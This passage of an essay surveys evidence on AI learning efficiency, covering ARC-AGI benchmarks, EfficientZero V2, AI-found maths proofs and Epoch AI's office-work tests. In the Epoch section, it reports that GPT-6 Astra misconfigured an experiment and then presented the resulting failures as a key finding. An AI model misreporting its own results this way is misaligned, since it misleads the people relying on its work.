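So many people gave up on the last version that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many of those who finished said they had managed it only by memorising the route.

Some of the missing clues depended on knowing facts about the world. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. What a key is for is learned knowledge, and it made people faster at a game they had never seen.

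Broader assumptions mattered even more, for example that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies show signs of both within their first five months, but they don't recognise particular objects quickly until about 18 months. These early assumptions may be among the priors that evolution supplies.

Priors can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and scored almost four times as much.

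Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 inputs, or just under a minute, while the program needed about 4 million. When new textures hid what the objects were, people took twice as long, but the program was little affected because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders. The program slowed down only when similar things no longer looked similar. Its designers had given it the one prior that similar things look similar, by having its network apply the same small filters across the whole screen.

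Visual priors don't seem to explain the whole gap. At 3,000 inputs a minute, 20 minutes is about 60,000 inputs, less than a sixtieth of what the program needed, and people were playing a larger game that was too hard for the program. But they still knew that things fall and what arrow keys do, and the average may overstate their ability because so many others quit. The researchers then made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

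### Two hours of Atari

Programs have since come to need much less practice, without starting from human knowledge of keys and ladders. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a program on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. It beat the human score on 15.

EfficientZero V2 learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. One neural network turns the screen into a list of numbers that describes the current state. Another takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any points scored. A third picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points a state will eventually lead to.

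Before each move, the program tries out several actions inside its model and follows the promising ones further. If it looks two steps ahead, the value of a plan is:

value = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × V

Here r₁ and r₂ are the points the program expects from the two steps, V is its estimate of the points after that, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the game is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks. Moving left might catch the ball and break a brick for 1 point on the second step, leaving a position worth 5 points, for a total of 0 + 0.9 + 4.05 = 4.95. Moving right might miss the ball and leave a position worth 1 point, for a total of 0.81. The program moves left, then trains its action-suggesting network to propose that move sooner next time.

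This makes better use of experience in two ways. Every new screen shows whether the model's last prediction was right, so the program can learn even when it isn't scoring. It can also go back to old screens and plan from them again with its improved model, so it doesn't have to evaluate them by the results of its earlier, weaker play.

The researchers scaled each score so that random play counts as 0 and the human score as 1. The program's median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. The median is the better summary because two games, Breakout (13.8) and Demon Attack (12.4), account for over 40 percent of the sum of all the scores.

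On some games the program learned almost nothing, probably because points are rare in them. It scored 0 on Freeway, where the human score was 29.6, and 100 on Private Eye, where the human score was 69,571. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person can guess this from seeing the chicken and the road, but random play scores 0, so a program that starts out knowing nothing may never score a point. Its model then learns to predict that no move will ever score, and the program can't use it to choose good moves. An earlier version of EfficientZero averaged 21.8 on Freeway, so early luck may matter a lot.

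EfficientZero V2 is a counterexample to the broadest form of the data claim, since it learned many games well from two hours of play each and no other data. But it didn't learn how to learn, because it learned each game separately and mastering Breakout didn't help it learn Pong.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Whether EfficientZero V2 learns Breakout more efficiently than a person depends on whether the person's earlier years of seeing and moving count as experience. François Chollet takes those years into account in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into skill at tasks it didn't know about in advance.

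By Chollet's definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and practise equally, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. He doesn't count skill alone as intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing the answers into a program or giving it unlimited practice.

The new tasks also have to differ from the practice. Chollet measures this by how much of the solution is left to work out after practice:

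generalisation difficulty = H(solution, given the practice solution) / H(solution)

H is the length of the shortest computer program that performs a given task. Suppose the shortest program that plays a new game well is 1,000 bits long. If the shortest program that performed perfectly during practice also plays the new game well, it needs no changes and the difficulty is 0. If turning it into the 1,000-bit program takes 600 bits of instructions, the difficulty is 0.6. There is no general way to calculate these lengths, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

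A fair test must therefore control for what test-takers already know about the world, but not for how they learn, because Chollet regards ways of learning as part of intelligence. He admits that the line between knowledge and ways of learning is partly subjective, since knowledge also speeds up learning, as the chess masters' templates did.

His solution was a test that requires only what people probably know from birth. He took his list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. It includes basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

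Critics partly accept the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test based on the definition may end up measuring skill at one kind of puzzle.

### A puzzle with no words

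Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), originally had 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of an input grid and its correct output, then a new input grid, and the test-taker must draw its output. Every puzzle uses a different rule, which is never stated. Every cell must be right, and the original test allowed three attempts.

One of Chollet's puzzles works roughly like this. In the first example, a red square is in column 2 and a blue square is in column 7 of the same row. In the output, the red square has moved to column 6. In the second example, both squares are in the same column, with red in row 9 and blue in row 3, and the red square moves to row 4. The test grid has red in column 9 and blue in column 3 of the same row, and the solver has to work out where the red square goes.

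"Move four columns to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Move towards the blue square until you touch it" fits both, and puts the red square in column 4. To find that rule, a solver needs to see the squares as objects and know that one object stops when it meets another, but it doesn't need language or any facts from school.

Because each rule is new, memorizing the answers to old puzzles doesn't help. Chollet also kept 200 puzzles secret so that developers couldn't write programs for them in advance. He found that people could solve most of the puzzles without practice, but no machine-learning method of the time seemed able to make progress. He warned that a thousand puzzles might share enough ideas to allow shortcuts. He also called his own claims about what a solution would mean "highly speculative".

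### From 0 to 91 percent

For years, scaling up language models barely raised scores on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model, had reached only 5 percent by 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that the blogger Willison (2024) reproduced. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, also holds competitions in which entries must solve secret puzzles. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during 2024.

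In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI with a budget of up to $10,000, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. Chollet still thought o3 could adapt to new tasks, and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need to change.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has more complex puzzles. ARC Prize found that the best entry in that year's competition solved 24 percent of the private puzzles, at 20 cents per puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) described the year's main advance as the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and improves it. But they thought leading models could still reason well only in areas their knowledge covered, which is close to what the doubters say about language models.

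In results released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and three other teams passed the 85 percent needed for the Grand Prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning systems can run without an internet connection, so they don't rely on the largest commercial models.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion parameters, which the project compressed to fit on four graphics chips. Several agents write and test programs that turn input grids into output grids, and another agent inspects and revises the results.

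GPT-3 was almost exactly the same size and couldn't solve any of the easier puzzles, so the number of parameters can't explain the improvement. Most of it must come from better training and the software around the model.

### Games with no stated rules

Chollet had suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would be better, scored by how much feedback a system needed before it could reliably do a task. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, applies this idea to small turn-based games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a set of permitted actions. The player gets no explanation of what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win.

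To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. Excluding people who got stuck makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system scores 100 percent only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. If the baseline for a level is 40 actions, a system that takes 40 gets full credit, one that takes 80 gets less, and one that takes 20 gets no bonus. A system that tries every action until something works therefore scores badly, even if it eventually solves the game.

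The best verified score by a model in March was 0.51 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent.

This puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the test's harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The standard harness didn't preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When OpenAI kept the reasoning, and condensed it whenever it grew too long, Sol's score tripled. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

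Zeng and colleagues went further without changing any model's parameters. Their harness, Schema, has a model write the rules of a game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 13.33 percent in the standard set-up. They reran Sol with more reasoning on the games where it had scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised the score somewhat. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system, baseline1, that reached 99 percent on the public games for $400. It also wrote and tested a model of each game in code.

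Like EfficientZero V2, these systems plan inside a learned model of the game, but they need far less play to build one. A language model has already learned about walls, keys and enemies, so it can propose a rule after one or two observations, whereas EfficientZero V2 has to adjust its parameters gradually until its predictions improve.

### Fewer actions than people

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, made most of this extra software unnecessary. On games that ARC Prize keeps off the public list, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. When the harness preserved the model's reasoning, Astra scored 99.9 percent, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

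Memory helped much more than longer reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7 percent at the lowest reasoning setting when its reasoning was preserved, but only 62.7 percent at the highest setting when it was not.

In one run with preserved reasoning, which scored 98.6 percent overall, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that leading models usually played about as efficiently as people once they had learned how a game worked.

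Astra's notes show how it kept track of what it had learned. In one game it invented a shorthand to record its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. In another set-up, where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze. It then added rules for fighting guards and a model of how patrols moved, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra's main results didn't depend on such tools, which the people in the baseline didn't have.

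Newer models have since been tested, and Faisal gives their scores:

| Percentage score on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, using a system that runs offline. The $700,000 Grand Prize is still unclaimed. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The system didn't adjust any parameters on the test games, so it learned in context, with the help of its saved files.

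### How far can a small system get?

All the top systems on ARC-AGI use language models trained on huge amounts of text. A few researchers have tried to solve its puzzles with almost no outside data, which more directly tests whether general AI needs vast learned information.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles themselves. It learned from the practice puzzles and from the examples in the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle had its own list of adjustable numbers, so the shared parameters could learn ideas common to many puzzles while the list recorded what was specific to that puzzle. Training took an hour and a half on a single gaming graphics card.

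The network solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, far more than GPT-3 or GPT-4o had. Vakde says its training data consisted of about a thousand puzzles. If a typical puzzle has about four pairs of grids and a typical grid is 9 by 10, those puzzles contain fewer than 800,000 coloured cells. Llama 3 was trained on about 20 million times as many tokens.

A system called CompressARC uses even less data. It trains a separate network on each puzzle, with no other data, and ARC Prize reports that it solves roughly 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1. It looks for the shortest description of each puzzle, since a short description usually has to capture the rule.

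In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural networks. Their program, AlexNot, also searches for short descriptions, but it writes them as readable computer programs. In the red-and-blue puzzle, "move red until it touches blue" is shorter than listing where every red square ends up, and it also works on the test grid. AlexNot keeps its best candidates and changes them, much as evolution does, while built-in pattern detectors suggest which changes to try. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each, at a cost of $0.000035.

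These results show that a learner can discover some new rules without absorbing vast amounts of information. But the small systems do much worse on the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where Vakde's network solved only 7 percent and CompressARC about 4 percent. AlexNot did better partly because its makers had built in knowledge about objects and shapes, a small-scale version of what Lenat tried with Cyc.

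The best small system so far is a network with 76 million parameters. Faisal reports that it scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after training from scratch. That is higher than the winning score of 2025, though on a different set of puzzles. A network trained from scratch has not been pretrained on web text, but it may have practiced on huge numbers of artificial puzzles. Frieder's system, which uses a model over 2,000 times larger, scored 87 percent on the same leaderboard.

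### What counts as experience?

For years, ARC was some of the best evidence for the ceiling claim. In 2025, when only a preview of ARC-AGI-3 existed, its developers wrote of the gap between people and machines in learning new games, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", as The Decoder reported. By their own measure, the kind of system the doubters said was limited has now closed that gap. Astra had never seen the games and still learned most levels in fewer actions than a typical person.

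One objection is that the test counts actions in the game but not the training that came before it. Chollet's definition counts that training as experience, which should count against the model. He wrote in 2019 that systems with much more built-in knowledge than people shouldn't take such a test. He also recommended avoiding tasks for which developers can generate new practice material at will, and grid games are easy to generate. Keeping the games secret stops a company from training on the exact test, but not on thousands of similar games.

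If that happened, the result would be less impressive, but the learning would still be real. Riopelle's monkeys also did well on new objects because they had practised on many similar problems. Success after such practice can't show how far the ability extends. ARC Prize says the result doesn't prove that Astra is general AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

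The reply also applies to people, since the human baseline leaves out their past. Dubey's players took about eleven times as long when they couldn't use what they knew about how things look. Some of the people ARC Prize tested had presumably played video games for years. If we count a model's training against it, we should also count a person's childhood, and perhaps evolution.

Counting both would probably still favour people, because a leading model takes in much more language than a person does. But language may be the wrong thing to count for a game of coloured squares, and nobody knows how much useful information people get from sight.

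The number of actions is the more relevant measure for the ceiling claim, which is about whether scaled-up systems can learn new things as well as people can, regardless of the resources used to build them. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that they can, at least in small, predictable worlds. The results fit the data claim better, because every system near the top of the leaderboard started from a model trained on a vast amount of text.

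ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test continual learning, so a model can get a perfect score even if it forgets each game before starting the next. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on a different ability, coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones.

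## Mathematics and office work: what data-heavy training has achieved

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a scaled-up model can learn small, predictable games as efficiently as a person, but general AI requires much more. If inefficient learning puts general AI out of reach, the limit should appear in the intellectual work people do for a living. AI companies have trained their models heavily for both mathematics and office work, with very different results.

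### How a company trains a skill

A company that wants its model to write due-diligence reports, which lawyers prepare before one business buys another, starts by paying lawyers to write realistic tasks, complete some of them as examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes job listings for this kind of work at Mercor and Surge, two firms that supply training data. One listing is for specialists who can turn old documents into polished Word files. He says the data industry earns billions of dollars a year.

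The model first learns to imitate the examples, then practises the tasks by reinforcement learning, with a program or another model marking its work. A common method called GRPO compares each of the hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task with the rest:

strength of the push = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts pass and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so each success gets a push of +4.4 and each failure a push of −0.2. Each rare success therefore has a large effect. But if all 1,000 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would have about a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding at all in 1,000 attempts. The experts' examples raise the model's chance of success enough for trial and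 error to work.

Patel, who regards this training as a way of producing data, thinks better data explains most recent progress. His evidence is how quickly competitors catch up. Models that anyone can download trail the leading ones by about four months. A competitor can train on a leading model's answers, but can't learn the fine details of the model's design from them.

That is suggestive, though the lag varies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Design ideas also spread through research papers and when employees change jobs, so a short lag doesn't show that data is all that matters.

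### Spreading the cost

Training a person on this much data would make no sense. Patel imagines someone who has to read all the public code on GitHub, the main website for sharing programs, before becoming a competent programmer. That person would reach retirement age early in the training, and even once fully trained could work on only one project at a time. A company, by contrast, trains a model once and can use what it learned in billions of sessions.

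To use invented numbers, if a skill needs 300 experts at $100,000 each and another $30 million of computing, the total is $60 million. That is 6 cents per use if the skill is used a billion times, but $60,000 per use if it is used only a thousand times. In the second case, hiring a person would almost certainly be cheaper.

Inefficient learning therefore matters little for common tasks, and Patel takes the AI companies' revenue as evidence that common tasks are worth a great deal. He thinks inefficient learning matters more in jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day. He counts software engineering among them and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

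### A conjecture about points on a page

An open problem in mathematics is an extreme case of an unfamiliar task. Nobody knows the solution, so no expert can write it out for a model to imitate. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved an open problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

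Erdős saw that a grid can have many more pairs of points at other distances. In a grid with gaps of 1, most points have 12 others at a distance of 5. Four are straight along the rows and columns. The other eight are 3 steps one way and 4 the other, which is also a distance of 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². This gives about 6*n* pairs, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns every distance of 5 into a distance of 1.

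To get even more pairs, one needs a squared distance that is the sum of two squares in many ways. The Gaussian integers help to find one. These are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. In this system, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Combining a factor of 5 with a factor of 13 gives:

(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*, so 65 = 4² + 7²

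(2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*, so 65 = 8² + 1²

Most points in a large grid therefore have 16 others at a distance of √65. Multiplying 65 by 17, another suitable prime, doubles this to 32. But each extra prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be much bigger before most points are far enough from the edge to have all these neighbours. As a result, the number of pairs grows only a little faster than *n*:

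*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant

As *n* grows, *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero and the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that mathematicians made little progress on the problem after that. The best upper limit, roughly *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

The OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong by showing that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is a tiny improvement for any number of points one could draw, since a billion raised to the power 1.014 is only about a third more than a billion. But as *n* grows, *C*/log log *n* eventually falls below 0.014, and from then on the new arrangements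 have more pairs than the old ones.

### What was new in the proof

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) explains that the proof starts from Erdős's method and replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems called algebraic number fields. These have more symmetries, which can produce many more differences of length one. To show that suitable fields exist, the proof uses infinite class field towers, which are endless chains of number fields, each built on the one before. It also uses Golod–Shafarevich theory, which can show that such a chain never ends.

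Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew all these tools, and the starting idea was 80 years old. The new discovery was that the tools could answer a question about distances on a flat surface, which surprised mathematicians in both fields.

The proof was not in the model's training data, and it drew an unexpected connection between two fields, which mathematicians admire in one another's work. One could still say that the model merely recombined stored content. It certainly needed a lot of that content, and extensive training data must have helped, because few people know both fields well. The number theorist Arul Shankar said the result shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, was more reserved. When he asked himself whether the proof had improved our understanding of geometry, he answered "a moderated yes".

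Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes an OpenAI model's proof as the first by an AI that would probably have appeared in a top mathematics journal if people had produced it alone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called it the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

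The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it software for searching through proofs, though its general training must have included a lot of mathematics. OpenAI was trying it on a collection of Erdős's problems, so we can't tell from this one success how often it fails.

A larger result followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for how prime numbers are spread out. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and other mathematicians confirmed that it passed. Anthropic has since used Claude to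 cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the ceiling claim. Systems that learn very inefficiently have solved problems that people, the most efficient learners we know of, had failed to solve for generations.

### Why mathematics suits this kind of training

No team of referees could check 250,000 pages with much confidence, but a computer can check a Lean proof line by line. Automatic checking also helps during training, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

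A company can therefore set problems that its own staff can't solve and still reward the right answers. It can also produce as many problems as it likes, much as AlphaGo Zero could generate endless games of Go. With this kind of training, a model can surpass the experts who helped to start it.

Office work seldom has such a check. A program can verify that a spreadsheet adds up, but it can't easily assess whether a report highlights the most important finding. Whoever marks the report must already have good judgement.

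### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

The research group Epoch AI tests models on the work its employees do. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, six models each tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

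*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. They still failed, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements.

The remaining errors can be serious. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still designed a cluttered chart.

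In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

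That preference could cause problems for training as well as for the work itself. If a model rates its own mediocre report above a good one, a company can't rely on it to mark thousands of practice reports and has to keep paying experts to do it.

The reliance on first attempts may be easier to fix. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent often got stuck at very different scores, and stayed there even with much more computing time. Each run kept exploring variations on a few similar ideas. The remedy was to periodically split the agent into several copies that kept the saved files but started new conversations, then continue from the copy that did best. Across 13 tasks, this improved the average score by 66 percent over a single run with the same computing power. Models did better on ARC-AGI-3 when they kept their earlier reasoning, but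 they seem to benefit from discarding some of it in open-ended research.

### How fast is the gap closing?

Models' results on Epoch AI's test have improved quickly. Early in 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate several of his own tasks, and the models failed all of them. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he gave a 5 percent chance that by the end of the year a model could analyse data and write a publishable article about it, and a 50 percent chance by late 2028 or early 2029. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it.

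Freelance work shows a similar trend from a lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the index began, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, partly because of better software around the model. At that rate, clients would still reject about five projects in six, although newer models have come out since.

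Whether this amounts to general AI depends partly on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requires only that an AI match most experts at most intellectual tks that can be done with a computer. By that definition, he says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with uneven gaps that are harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes. He excludes dealing with other people, which is a large part of most jobs.

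### The student who practised too much

To explain this unevenness, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming in his 2025 interview with Patel. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best competitors in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks that models resemble the first student, only more so. Companies collect every contest problem they can find and create many more, so the resulting skill unsurprisingly doesn't carry over well to other work.

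He also described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises but introduces a second bug, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He suspected that researchers were partly to blame for models doing much better on public tests than in ordinary use, because they often design training tasks with those tests in mind.

Epoch's results fit this account reasonably well, since two models with similar benchmark scores did very different work. Performance also varies somewhat between technical fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

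The mathematical proofs are the main difficulty for Sutskever's comparison. His first student wins contests by recognising familiar kinds of problem, and wouldn't be expected to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years. Heavy practice evidently produces more than contest tricks, at least in a subject where a company can check the answers.

### Skills with no record to learn from

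Even a much more efficient learner needs something to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Reed (2026) argues that the necessary data doesn't exist for most skills. The internet is full of code, which is the actual work of programming, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. There is no equivalent of GitHub, he writes, for negotiating with an armed group or closing an investment deal. He compares learning from descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

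Reed thinks simulations wouldn't solve the problem, because a company can't simulate customers whose preferences it doesn't know. Someone would also have to judge success in the simulation. He cites a programming test in which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed still expects AI to surpass people eventually, but only after companies have used it throughout the economy and collected data there.

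Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It accepts that today's methods would need millions of worked examples for every job. But the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then use the automated researchers to find a learning method as efficient as a person's. AI could then learn each job from about as much experience as a new employee needs, and companies could gather that much in a few months.

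The argument relies on a distinction between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, can master either game. So a good learning method found inside a data centre would probably work outside it too.

Forethought does expect delays to AI progress. Companies now improve their data mostly by drawing on human experts, and once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself. AI systems doing research would also invent techniques that no textbook explains. Today's models learned standard techniques from millions of articles and programs, so they may be worse at using techniques they invent themselves. Neither problem has to stop progress from accelerating. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50%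 longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before.

Forethought's reply answers part of Reed's argument. A new employee also starts with no data from the job and learns by doing it, so a lack of data wouldn't permanently stop a system that learns as well as a person. Reed's stronger point is that researchers can't tell which learning method is best without testing methods on a wide range of real problems. Forethought replies that researchers would have some real tasks to test on, but it doesn't show that those tasks would be varied enough.

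The plan also depends on AI being able to invent learning methods, and early results are poor. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could match a recent technique they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved at most 15 percent of the technique's gains. The test covered only one technique, but it is close to the kind of invention the plan requires.

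### When might general AI arrive?

In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, expected general AI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human mental abilities. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65 percent chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to the news site Digg. Legg's standard is lower, since a minimal AGI only has to do the mental tasks that people typically can. It would have to be able to learn a new job, as most people can, but it wouldn't have to prove a famous conjecture, which few people could do.

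In 2025 Sutskever guessed that it would take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person. In forecasts from the same year, discussed by thezvi, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email. In the same discussion, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought that poor learning on the job might persist until someone suddenly finds a trick that fixes it, in which case steady trends would be of little use in predicting when that will happen.

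### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Hassabis has proposed a demanding test of invention, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would try to derive general relativity. Albert Einstein completed this theory of gravity in 1915.

Much of the material for general relativity was available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and two years later he realised that a person falling freely would not feel gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. The missing idea was that matter curves space and time, and that we experience this curvature as gravity.

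Like the unit distance proof, Einstein's theory needed mathematics from a field that most people working on the problem had never studied. But the OpenAI model had a precise question to answer, whereas a model with only the knowledge of 1911 would have to decide that gravity needed a new theory, and then work out what sort. It could at least check its answer against Mercury's orbit, because the finished theory accounts for the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century without any adjustment.

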